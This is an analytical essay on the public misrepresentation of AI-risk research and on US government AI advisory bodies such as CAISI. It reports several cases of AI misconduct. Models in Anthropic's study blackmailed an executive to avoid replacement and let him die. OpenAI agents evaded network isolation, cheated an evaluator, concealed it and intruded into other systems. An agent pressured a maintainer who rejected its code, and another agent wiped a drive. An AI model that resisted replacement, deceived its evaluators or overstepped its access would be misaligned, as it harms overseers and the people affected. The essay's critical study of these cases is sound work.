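In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read company emails showing that the company planned to replace it with another AI system and that an executive was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or try to prevent it by threatening to reveal the affair.

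The rates below come from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, and the news site iAfrica. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not process the original scenario correctly, so Anthropic left them out of the main results and tested them on an adjusted version.

| Model | Version of the test | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 96 |
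| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 80 |
| Grok 3 Beta | Original | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Adjusted | 12 |
| o3 | Adjusted | 9 |
| o4-mini | Adjusted | 1 |

The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer better options, such as raising the problem with somebody. In an even more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Most models did so at least some of the time. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived", but it also argued that similar behaviour in models from different companies pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one developer's mistake.

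Errors appeared almost immediately. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, wrote that 96 per cent of top AI models had chosen blackmail. The figure was the share of test runs in which a single model, out of 16 tested, did so. A sympathetic essay, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, put every model's blackmail rate above 80 per cent, which is slightly too high for DeepSeek-R1 and far too high for o4-mini.

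By April 2026 the study had reached US political television. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, as saying that "every single one" of the models went beyond its permissions and "burrowed into systems" it had no authority to enter. It also quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the council that advises the US president on science and technology, who instead called the study irresponsible.

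Atkins was right that the problem was not confined to one company's models. Even o4-mini produced blackmail in 1 per cent of its runs. But "every single one" suggests that all the models did this routinely, and three of them seldom did. The claim about burrowing into systems matches the findings less well. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the model access to the emails, so it misused information it was allowed to see. Anthropic did report attempts to evade safeguards and steal company secrets in other scenarios, and Atkins may have been thinking of those. The difference matters because a firm worried about break-ins would tighten its passwords, which would not stop an agent that already has them. Atkins also seems to have understated the main result, since Fox Business reports the claim that an AI system escalated to blackmail "in one case".

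Sacks said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get blackmail. The essay defending the study also mentions hundreds of iterations, so he was probably about right, though neither he nor the essay gives a source for a precise count. If the researchers needed that many attempts to find a scenario that worked, the 96 per cent blackmail rate in the final version is almost no guide to how models would behave in ordinary offices, and Sacks's point is fair against anyone who treats it as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the study's conclusion, because the scenario also worked on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. As the essay argues, a test can show that a behaviour is possible without showing how common it is.

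He went too far in saying that blackmail was "really the only logical result". The model could have accepted its replacement, and in the adjusted test o4-mini avoided blackmail 99 times out of 100. His view that the models were following a kind of instruction, not scheming, is reasonable. Summerfield and colleagues say much the same about experiments of this type, because the researcher supplies both the goal and the path to it. Someone could answer that nobody told the models to threaten anyone, but the two sides can disagree about what the result means without misquoting the study.

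"Irresponsible" is a value judgement too. But Sacks also said that the researchers wanted a "headline-grabbing result", a claim about their motives for which the Fox Business report gives no evidence. Much of his criticism repeated limits that the researchers had published themselves. A scientist could reasonably find this more discouraging than being misquoted, because Sacks used the researchers' careful caveats as evidence of bad faith.

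Finally, Sacks said that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild". His claim is consistent with the incidents below if he meant blackmail by an AI trying to avoid replacement, but it was already false if he meant AI systems deceiving or pressuring people outside a laboratory.

### Nearly 700 incidents on X

The month before, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) had reported a search for such cases. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK's AI Security Institute partly funded the study. They collected about 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and either scheming or a strong reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat. One language model filtered out about 95 per cent of them. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to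 9 for strength of evidence. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

The threshold for counting an incident was lower than "698 cases of scheming" suggests. A score of 5 meant that the behaviour looked more like misalignment or concealment than an ordinary mistake, but that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The researchers called the incidents "scheming-related" because many involved misalignment or concealment but not both.

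In the only incident that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library, and a volunteer turned it down. The agent then published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which included nothing like this. The agent had tried to pressure a person who stood in the way of its task, though not through blackmail. This happened two months before Sacks spoke.

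A collection like this can show that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories, as long as the screenshots are genuine. It can also suggest experiments, but it can't show how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many conversations went well and never appeared on X. Many programmers on X enjoy posting about odd behaviour, which raises the count, but companies often forbid their staff to share transcripts, which lowers it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists only 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The two totals don't conflict, since METR and the London team gathered and judged their cases differently, but a politician could cite whichever one supported their argument.

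The team counted 65 incidents in the first month, October, and 319 in the last, March, which is 4.9 times as many. The news site Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often". But incidents can increase this much without any session becoming riskier. If agents misbehave in one session out of 1,000, incidents rise from 65 to 319 when the number of sessions rises from 65,000 to 319,000. The researchers listed wider use, more capable models and changes in what people report as possible causes. They also showed that posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more online discussion is a poor explanation on its own. However, their abstract refers to an increase in "real-world incidents" without adding "reported", so journalists who repeated the claim are not solely to blame.

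The study also appears in a database that governments consult. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes nearly 700 documented cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and deceiving people. An AI system wrote the summary, which leaves out the scoring and the doubts about authenticity. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views, but a government official in a hurry may miss the warning.

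Bordoloi, a columnist for the Indian site Sify, objected that the study's language claimed more than its data supported. This objection to the study's method is fair to raise, since the researchers themselves said it was hard to be sure that any particular incident was scheming. Their worst cases of lost data could easily have been blunders. In one, a coding agent that was supposed to clear a cache wiped a user's whole drive, including years of photographs.

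### How likely is extinction?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The paper's summary called these outcomes "as bad as human extinction", which is accurate if one accepts the comparison, but makes it easy to forget that people survive in some of them.

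Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports the result as roughly 40 per cent of respondents giving more than a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes". This changes the finding in two small ways. A catastrophe could be a disaster that kills millions but that humanity survives, which is not what the survey asked about. "At least 10 per cent" has also become "more than 10 per cent", which could matter a lot because people like round numbers. If 25 out of 100 respondents answered exactly 10 per cent and 15 answered higher, 40 gave at least 10 per cent but only 15 gave more. Field was summarising earlier research as background and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Small errors like these can change a finding considerably before a politician hears of it.

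A similar estimate changed within a single newspaper article in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the article attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from about ten years to about four. Whoever wrote the summary probably combined Hubinger's number with a date from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and whom the article also quotes as saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

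O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could see the future, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They quote its question correctly, so this is a dispute about whether the question was worth asking. In their own survey, 3 per cent of answers about researchers' single greatest worry concerned existential risk. It would be a misrepresentation to turn that into "97 per cent of AI researchers aren't worried about extinction", because a person can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud next year.

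A politician could mislead an audience by citing only one of two accurate figures from Field's survey of 111 experts. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two views are consistent, and some respondents must have agreed with both.

### Two claims from 2023

These habits predate the current argument. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter opened by saying that extensive research had shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) among its evidence. That paper warned about biased training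 data, environmental costs and fluent text that fools people into seeing a mind behind it. It did not argue that language models were close to competing with human intelligence, and its main authors objected publicly.

They complained partly that the letter misrepresented their paper by using it to support a premise they rejected. They also thought the letter's concern with powerful future systems distracted people from the harm companies were already doing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone claimed their support only for the sentence in question, not for the whole letter. But they disputed that sentence itself, so his reply didn't answer the charge of misrepresentation, though it would be a good defence against a charge of implied endorsement.

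Later that year the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a large error in the opposite direction. It told a UK House of Lords inquiry that advocates of AI safety rules often pointed to the "black box" nature of AI models, and that recent advances had "resolved this issue". A model is a black box in that its developers can see its calculations but can't explain most of them well enough to predict its behaviour. Researchers had made some progress, but nobody had solved the problem. A discussion paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit, held that November, said there was "little understanding of the internal mechanisms" behind models' behaviour, according to Rappler's *AI seeking to ‘reduce human control’ among risks tackled*.

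The firm could have made honest policy arguments, such as that governments don't need to understand a model's insides to regulate its uses, or that releasing a model openly lets more people study it. Instead, it understated the problem by telling a legislature that scientists had solved it when they had not. The harm was spread across many researchers, so no single one could complain of being misquoted, and nobody was specifically responsible for correcting the record.

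### The UN panel's brief

Errors are much harder to separate from disagreements in the dispute over the UN scientific panel's first thematic brief. The brief, published on 21 September 2026, concerned AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

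The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hedged its conclusions carefully. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, made no recommendations, and added that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was less restrained. Although it said the immediate lesson was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity, it called the possibility that training leads agents to adopt their own goals the "more insidious and grave concern" and said the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". Common Dreams quoted that last word accurately in its headline, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

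Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of blaming models for what companies did. In their view, the system worked as its makers built it to. They say OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They think liability law already gives governments enough reason to act, without a contested story about catastrophe.

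They also object to the brief's language. The panel explained that it used words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel then forgot its own warning, for example by writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. This criticism seems good, and anyone can check it against the text. Others had gone much further with the same material. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as three successive "AI civilisations" with their own acts of self-sacrifice.

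The charge of shifting the blame is only partly accurate, though, as a description of what the panel wrote. The panel listed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which were the responsibility of people. It also discussed civil liability, and noted that courts might struggle to decide what caused the damage and what counted as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues quote several of these passages. Their argument is about emphasis, and the press release gives it some support. In Parkhurst's terms, they are objecting to issue bias in the panel's choice of case and framing.

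Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the panel's July report by comparing definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". In its own definition, the panel says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither humans nor objectives.

The argument about words rests on a factual question about the agents. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and thinks the incident revealed nothing surprising, because the test required getting past network restrictions and hacking servers. The panel replies, in effect, that nobody had asked the agents to cheat the evaluator and conceal it. Both could be true, since an incident can involve both corporate negligence and misalignment. The agents may have used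 the skills OpenAI wanted in pursuit of a result it did not want, on a network it had failed to secure. OpenAI would be responsible whatever caused the agents' behavior, but the cause is still worth finding out.

A panel member might well feel misrepresented by a headline saying the panel "sees misalignment" where others see misconduct. But an adviser who can't tolerate such criticism would struggle in any public role, and a government that shielded its experts from it would not be helping them.

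### Attacks on motives

In September 2026, Hubinger's and Coxon's warnings spread widely, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that President Trump responded by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He blamed a "conspiracy" that benefited only China, and accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

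When Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", he was saying that the people giving them know they are false. Nothing in the report of his posts supports that. Hubinger had insisted that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" what they say, and Coxon had given up a job over it. They may be badly wrong without lying. Trump could have said, as many people do, that the risk was small or that losing a race with China would be worse, and he would not have misrepresented anyone.

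The remark also did not reflect what scientists had formally told governments. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the International AI Safety Report published that February said AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the risk unusually ambiguous. A president could have quoted the report to reassure the public, at least until the summer's incidents made people wonder whether it was still up to date.

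Sacks made a more specific accusation when he told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anyone can examine that interest, but critics have also accused the same companies of the opposite motive. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, the computer scientist John Thickstun calls their incident reports a "sales pitch" that makes the technology look powerful and attracts investment. Salvaggio similarly describes extinction warnings as free advertising, but he is describing their effect and does not say that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, intends it.

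A company might both fear lawsuits and enjoy the publicity, so neither theory is absurd. But the agents did break into Hugging Face, whatever the company's motives, and those motives have no bearing on whether a more capable system would be harder to stop. The accusation of profiting from fear also fits some experts much better than others. An AI company's employee may own shares in it, while a university researcher on the UN panel has no model to sell, but people can easily lump the two together in public debate.

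Researchers can correct a wrong percentage by publishing the right one, but further evidence is much less likely to persuade someone who thinks they are lying, because it comes from the same people. Trump's posts that day also told "Traitors, and Leakers" to "BEWARE". He did not say whom he meant, so a scientist considering a role in Washington has reason to worry about being targeted as well as misquoted.

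## Are AI experts withdrawing from government advice?

If fear of being misquoted or attacked is keeping AI experts out of government, this should be easiest to see at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, whose scientists evaluate products that the White House, the security agencies and some very rich companies all want a say over. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its results and had lost an unknown number of staff. However, most of these problems began with government decisions, and it is hard to find one expert who clearly chose to leave because of them.

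### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release.

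The earliest reported case of political pressure involved another part of NIST. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to make several AI systems misbehave, an exercise known as red-teaming. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

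NIST never published the finished report, as a participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website. The participant invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The political explanation is plausible but unproven. One participant suspected the report's coverage of diversity was the problem, and a former NIST employee said such studies had been very difficult to release under Biden too.

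The researchers were willing to do the work and wrote up what they found, so the case isn't evidence of withdrawal. Withholding a whole report isn't clearly misrepresentation either. If *Wired*'s account is right, officials were worried about a government that had not yet taken office or had only just done so.

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that she announced it on LinkedIn, but gives no reason. Directors appointed under one president often leave when another takes office, voluntarily or not. Later that month, the press reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) concluded that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for".

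In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. He complained that officials had used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations", and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. A safety researcher might reasonably have disliked the new name, but the centre continued its testing.

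Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director of the government's AI-testing unit in April 2026 and was gone within a week. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had simply selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

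These accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. He did not choose to leave in either account, so this was a dismissal even if it was recorded as a resignation. It may still have discouraged others from taking government jobs. An Anthropic researcher considering one could now expect to lose it within days because of their former employer, which is a good reason to stay put and is unrelated to being misquoted.

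His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. At first the centre seemed to be growing in importance. In May it announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down.

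On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. This annoyed some of their colleagues, who thought CAISI was already doing the work the order gave to others.

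Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was also displeased. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asks the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Budd particularly valued its reports on security flaws in Chinese models, which had helped American businesses avoid them.

The centre went on testing models in private, but officials do not seem to have paid much attention to the results. In June the government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models for almost three weeks. CAISI had apparently tested one of them a few days before, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people with influence over the president, with the evaluations having little effect. In July the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle,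 a new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

Fall resigned on 20 July. The administration did not say why, although a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. In its April announcement, which Mitchell quotes, the department had introduced him as the next director without mentioning a short term. The official may have been trying to make an awkward exit look planned, or nobody may have thought to mention the arrangement in April. The ban on publishing may have frustrated Fall, but there is no public evidence that it did.

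The department expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it had not, and the head of NIST was still the centre's acting director. The centre had by then been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

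In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still worked there. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that critics worried the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring more money and influence. Nobody in the report says the White House had already changed a finding.

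| Event | Who seems to have decided | Type |
|---|---|---|
| NIST withholds the red-teaming report, around January 2025 | Government officials | Nobody left |
| Kelly leaves, February 2025 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Change of name and purpose, June 2025 | Lutnick | Nobody left |
| Burns goes, April 2026 | White House or Commerce Department | Dismissal |
| Public reports stop, June 2026 | White House officials | Nobody left |
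| Fall resigns, July 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Other staff leave, by November 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Staff report informally to the White House, autumn 2026 | Trump administration | Nobody left |

The table contains one dismissal and no confirmed withdrawal. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. At least one of the three, Burns, had wanted to stay, so the count does not show that all three chose to leave.

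The ban on publishing could make future misrepresentation much harder to correct. If an official had misdescribed one of CAISI's reports in May, the scientists could have pointed to the text, but if an official misdescribes an unpublished test today, they would have to leak it or keep quiet. Nobody has shown that an official misstated a CAISI finding, but an expert considering a job there would have less protection than before.

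They would also have less reason to expect anyone to listen. If candidates have been turning down the director's job since July, the centre's lack of influence could be enough to explain it. Or the White House may not have made anyone a serious offer, because it was still deciding what the centre was for.

### What the people who left said

Some AI advisers left the US government by choice. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, stepped down in August 2025 after about four months. He explained that the plan was finished and called the job "the honor of a lifetime", MeriTalk reports. Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI policy, announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason but also spoke warmly of the job, and said he would keep working on the challenges AI posed for the country, according to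 Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

People who leave government jobs tend to be polite about them, especially if they might want another one, so Ball's and Krishnan's farewells are weak evidence of what they privately thought. But Ball's explanation fits the timing, and neither man is an AI safety researcher.

Paul Christiano was still at the AI Safety Institute in the summer of 2026, after the change of president, the institute's change of name, Burns's dismissal and the ban on public reports. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded a non-profit organisation to study the subject before joining the institute.

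In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board. He kept his government post as a senior technical adviser but agreed to take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This is the clearest example in AI of an expert limiting a government role, and the evident reason was a conflict of interest. The government may lose as much from this as it would from some resignations, because evaluating models is the centre's main job and Christiano is probably its best-known scientist.

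None of these people is reported to have complained that the government misrepresented their work, and no well-known AI safety researcher has announced that they were refusing or leaving a government role for that reason. Some may have refused quietly. However, AI safety researchers often post about their disagreements with companies and with each other, so if many of them had turned a government down over misrepresentation, one or two would probably have said so.

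### Three disputes from 2019 and 2020

Experts were arguing about whether to lend their names to AI bodies before CAISI existed. The best-known early dispute at a governmental body concerned the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members and published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of its few ethicists. He and a colleague had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that choose their own targets and government scoring of citizens.

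Members from industry objected to the term, and the final guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the Commission published them. He called the process "ethics washing", meaning that companies encourage long ethics debates to delay laws and reassure the public.

Metzinger's complaint is close to one about implied endorsement, because he feared that companies would use the experts' guidelines to make their products look trustworthy. The group had watered down its own text, which was a feeble compromise but not quite misrepresentation. Metzinger lost the argument within the group and then criticized the result publicly. He did not resign, and he still thought the guidelines were the best anywhere. Like many of the COVID-19 advisers, he was unhappy about how others might use his work but carried on.

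The second dispute involved a company, Google, which announced an eight-member external council in March 2019 to advise it on AI ethics. Google named Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, as a member, but within days he said he had declined the invitation because the council was not the right forum for him. Google employees meanwhile protested against another member, the head of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google scrapped the council in early April, before it had met.

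Acquisti withdrew from Google's advisory council after his name had appeared in the company's announcement, but his short statement didn't accuse Google of misusing it. He may have objected to another member, doubted that the council would have any power, or disliked advising a company at all.

In the third case, also non-governmental, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership as a non-profit forum for discussing AI with academics and campaigners. Access Now's main stated reason for leaving was that it had seen no sign that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes. It also said that the two organisations increasingly disagreed about banning facial recognition and similar surveillance.

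Only Metzinger was advising a government, and he stayed. Experts also had much less reason to feel a duty to Google or the partnership than to a government, since few people feel obliged to help a company protect its reputation.

### Who agreed to serve

While CAISI was losing directors, other governments had no trouble finding experts. The UN secretary-general chose the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel from more than 2,600 candidates. About 100 experts contributed to the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and more than 100 to the second in February 2026. The European Commission set up its scientific panel for up to 60 experts.

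The UN's figure is the most useful of these because it counts the people who applied. The size of a panel mostly reflects how many seats a government created. A European panel with 60 seats would be the same size whether 70 people applied or 7,000.

Even the UN's figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If 5,200 people would have applied but misrepresentation had put off half of them, the UN would still have had 65 candidates for each seat. The secretary-general could easily have filled the panel without noticing who was missing. The candidates also came from every field that AI affects, including medicine, law and economics, so the total is little evidence about safety researchers. A seat on a UN panel is also prestigious enough to attract some people who have little interest in giving advice.

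The figures rule out a general boycott. The UN panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report and is among the scientists in the field most often attacked in public. If such attacks reliably drove AI safety experts out of advisory work, he would probably have left.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a fairer comparison for CAISI because its scientists do similar work. Transformer reports that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff in July 2026 and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer added half of a two-year loan to reach $15 million. Both put the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

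The British institute also seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their newest models that summer, both listed weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. Experts who want their tests to be used would have good reason to prefer the British institute, even if officials in both countries were equally careful when quoting them. But its larger staff could also be due entirely to its larger budget.

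### Other reasons to stay away

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. AI companies pay leading researchers far more than any government does, and they have the computers and unreleased models that many researchers want to work with. Some people still accept a government salary, as Burns and Christiano did. Their careers also show how easily the two kinds of work overlap, since Burns came from Anthropic and Christiano went on to OpenAI's board.

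Misrepresentation can help keep experts out of advisory roles even when they truthfully say they left for better pay. In the simple model, the original expert (with *B* at 10, *L* at 8, *a* at 0.3 and *C* at 1) accepts a role if the chance of misrepresentation is 0.2, because the expected benefit of 3 exceeds the expected cost of 2.6. If a company then offers them a better job, their time becomes more valuable and *C* rises to 2. The expected cost is now 3.6, so they refuse the advisory role and truthfully give the better job as their reason. But if nobody ever misrepresented advisers, the cost would be only 2, and they would accept the role despite the company's offer.

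Conflict-of-interest rules exclude some experts who are willing to serve. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher who owns shares in an AI company may have to sell them or stand aside. Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of companies that provide AI systems. These rules are sensible, but they exclude many of the people who best understand the most advanced models, because few people outside the companies can study those models closely. Their absence from government panels is therefore not evidence that they are unwilling to advise.

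Security clearance has a similar effect and is probably becoming more important in the United States. Normally only citizens can get clearance, and many leading AI researchers are foreign. Trump's executive order made the new test of hacking abilities classified, and outside scientists can't give much useful advice about a test they aren't allowed to see. In August the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

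Secrecy might also make misrepresentation worse. A scientist with a clearance who hears a minister exaggerate a classified result could go to prison for correcting it with the real figure. Some experts may avoid classified work for this reason, and any statistics would count them simply as people without a clearance.

Governments may also be asking for less advice, so a fall in the number of experts advising them wouldn't necessarily mean that experts are refusing. The planned cuts at NIST, the withdrawn announcement and CAISI's absence from Gold Eagle all suggest this. So does the US vote against appointing the UN panel in February 2026, when almost every other country that voted was in favour.

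However, there is plenty of evidence that the government still wants expert advice on AI. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI gave CAISI more models to test. One bill in Congress would authorise $20 million for the centre, and another draft would authorise $100 million. Trump has asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. But demand for advice that the public can read seems to have fallen. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

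Experts also have more places to do useful work than they did a few years ago. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have encouraged independent firms to check the companies' safety practices. A scientist who wants to find dangerous flaws in new models might do it faster at one of these firms than in a government office that can't publish. But the companies can limit what the firms see or stop working with them, so the scientist would depend on the companies whose products they test instead of on politicians.

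### Does a public warning replace advice?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the AI industry. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His resignation doesn't show that experts are withdrawing from government advice, because he left a company and there is no sign that he had ever held an advisory role or turned one down.

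He got politicians' attention more effectively than most advisers do. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that members of both parties responded within days, including some who had rarely said much about AI. One Republican asked for a special session of Congress. Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator who was already writing an AI bill, said it should make companies work with "government experts" to test their models. Trump, who had dismissed the warnings as a hoax, later set up a Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence.

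The timing suggests that Coxon's warning increased the demand for expert advice, though it wasn't the only cause. Six members of the House had already proposed compulsory security audits in July, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems before he spoke. Klobuchar's proposal would require more government scientists, and someone would have to advise Congress on what makes a good test.

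Public warnings and private advice also serve different purposes. Coxon could tell millions of people in his own words that companies were being reckless, without a minister softening the message. But he was in no position to comment on a draft regulation or tell an official in confidence which safeguard was likely to fail first. A legislator alarmed by his posts would still need someone who could do both.

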